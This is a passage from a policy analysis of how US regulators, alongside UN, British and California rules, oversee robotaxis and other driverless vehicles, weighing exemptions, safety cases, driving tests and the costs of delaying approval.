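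In July 2026, Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The decision came with a promise that the rules would evolve "as Zoox's technology advances", according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider effort that may eventually allow robotaxis without brake pedals. NHTSA is reviewing other applications, including one from Robomart for a driverless delivery vehicle.

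Adjustable terms suit a system whose software and territory keep changing, and they fit the earlier argument for letting a fleet with uncertain risk grow in stages. The law generally limits a company to 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12 months, and Zoox's type of exemption lasts up to two years. If a company added 2,500 cars at the start of each year and each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 375 million miles in two years. With no deaths, that would be enough to show that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. But if they were three times as deadly, they would kill 11 or 12 people over that distance, so the evidence NHTSA requires before each expansion is as important as the cap.

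The arrangement has a serious gap, however, because NHTSA cannot use exemption terms to control a company that adds an ADS to an ordinary car, no matter how poor the software is.

NHTSA is also rewriting the standards that make exemptions necessary. It has proposed changes to the rules on gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tyre labels, brakes and lights. Morrison says the aim is to keep the performance requirements but remove requirements tied to a particular design. Most of these changes are reasonable individually, but together they could let vehicles without controls meet every standard, and NHTSA would then lose its chance to set operating terms through exemptions. If the performance standard for automated driving is not ready by then, these vehicles will face less federal scrutiny before deployment than they do now.

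The brake proposal has drawn particular opposition. TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw it and said automated vehicles need a proper federal framework. AAMVA wants cars to keep manual brake controls so that passengers and emergency crews can use them. A pedal might help a firefighter stop a rolling car, but it could also let a passenger interfere with a manoeuvre. Tests with passengers and firefighters would be a better basis for deciding whether to require a pedal than past practice.

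Tesla's Cybercab, another robotaxi without traditional controls, has become a test of self-certification. Tesla put Cybercabs into service in Austin without going through the exemption process, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to Techdirt. Ann Carlson, a former acting NHTSA head, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated" with Tesla.

If the agency finds that the Cybercab does not comply with the standards, it can seek a recall and penalties, but passengers will already have ridden in it. A finding that the car complies would not show that it drives well.

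### The UN, British and California rules

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour. NHTSA had asked for comments in January on a draft of the rules that combined several of the changes now under discussion in Washington. The draft set requirements for driving and for dealing with users, and it required a safety management system, a credible test programme, a safety case and monitoring after deployment.

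Under the international agreement, the American vote for these rules obliges the United States to consider adopting them, but it may decide not to. The rules would also work differently in the United States. An official can examine the safety case before sale in countries with prior approval, but an American manufacturer would judge its own unless Congress or NHTSA gave that job to someone else. In its national strategy, the department says it wants other countries to recognise self-certification, so it does not seem inclined to give it up.

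Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 goes further. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and services with nobody ready to take over the driving need a licensed operator. Officials can investigate incidents, and a company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

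The British law also sets a different benchmark. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes the drunk and distracted drivers in the American benchmarks. Without mileage data for careful drivers, British officials will have to rely more on models of good driving, staged tests and judgement than on crash rates.

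California already requires permits. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has to report it to the state. Emergency officials can also send a message marking off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. A fire department can measure whether a company meets that limit, which it can't do with a general duty to cooperate. Queues are also less likely to cause delays, because one instruction can go to the whole fleet. However, a car waiting for a remote agent may still be stuck inside the area.

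Permits give California a faster remedy than federal law usually offers, as its November ban on Waymo's freeway trips showed. But a permit covers only one state, and the ban did not require Waymo to stop its freeway trips elsewhere.

### Delay and outdated rules

Developers and their supporters make a strong argument that if a fleet is safer than human drivers, delaying its approval leads to more deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2025, about 100 a day.

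Waymo's cars drive about 180 million miles a year. At the rates in its safety data, they have about two crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance, while human drivers would have about 39. A three-month suspension would lead to roughly nine more serious crashes if people drove the same miles instead, so a regulator should not order one just to correct paperwork.

The calculation is very different for an update. The old version would keep driving while officials reviewed the new one, and the fleet would have about 0.5 serious crashes on average in three months. An update that halved the rate would prevent about 0.25 crashes over that time, while one that made serious crashes ten times as frequent would add between four and five. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile even for an update that was much more likely to be good than bad. Urgent repairs need an exception, since waiting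 would leave a known fault on the road. Reviews by officials may still be too slow for routine releases, but the harm from delay is a poor argument against a company taking longer over its own tests.

New companies fall between these cases because nobody outside them knows yet how safe their cars are. Letting a new company start with a small fleet has fewer downsides than a ban and produces the evidence needed for a decision.

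The other argument for lighter rules is that rules go out of date. Officials complained in a federal notice of January 2026 that many standards contain details suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, and that these can hold back safer designs. A driving test written around today's cameras, lidar and road users could go out of date even faster, perhaps within a few years, and NHTSA would need a new rulemaking to change it.

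Safety cases are easier to keep up to date than tests, because the developer can change the argument along with the technology, but they depend on the assessor's judgement. Tests are easier for NHTSA to enforce but cover less. Using both seems better than using either alone, with tests to check for a minimum level of competence and a safety case to cover the rare hazards, updates and remote operations that the tests leave out.

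### What the proposals would cover

The table compares the changes with the three difficulties. The last row lists requirements that none of the federal proposals described here would clearly set.

| Change | Status in December 2026 | Rare failures | Risk that changes from second to second | Systems spread over cars, staff, maps and networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving tests | NHTSA planned an advance notice for October | Catch common weaknesses but few rare ones | Can time detection and braking in set scenes | Only if remote staff and networks take part |
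| Safety cases | In two House bills; AV STEP proposed in 2025 | Reveal doubtful assumptions but set no limit | Can require evidence about monitors | Can cover the whole operation |
| Crash reporting | In force; permanent rule in preparation | Finds defects, but gives no rates without mileage | Records crashes after the event | Misses most stranded cars and blocked emergency crews |
| New guidance | In preparation; voluntary | Could set conditions for growth | Little direct effect | Expected to cover remote staff, updates and emergencies |
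| Exemption terms | In use, but only for vehicles that do not meet the FMVSS | Let a fleet grow in stages | Could restrict speed, roads or weather | Could include terms for remote staff |
| **Not covered** | | A maximum rate of fatal failures, and the evidence needed after each update | A time budget, with limits on missed dangers and false alarms | Enough capacity for many cars that need help at once |
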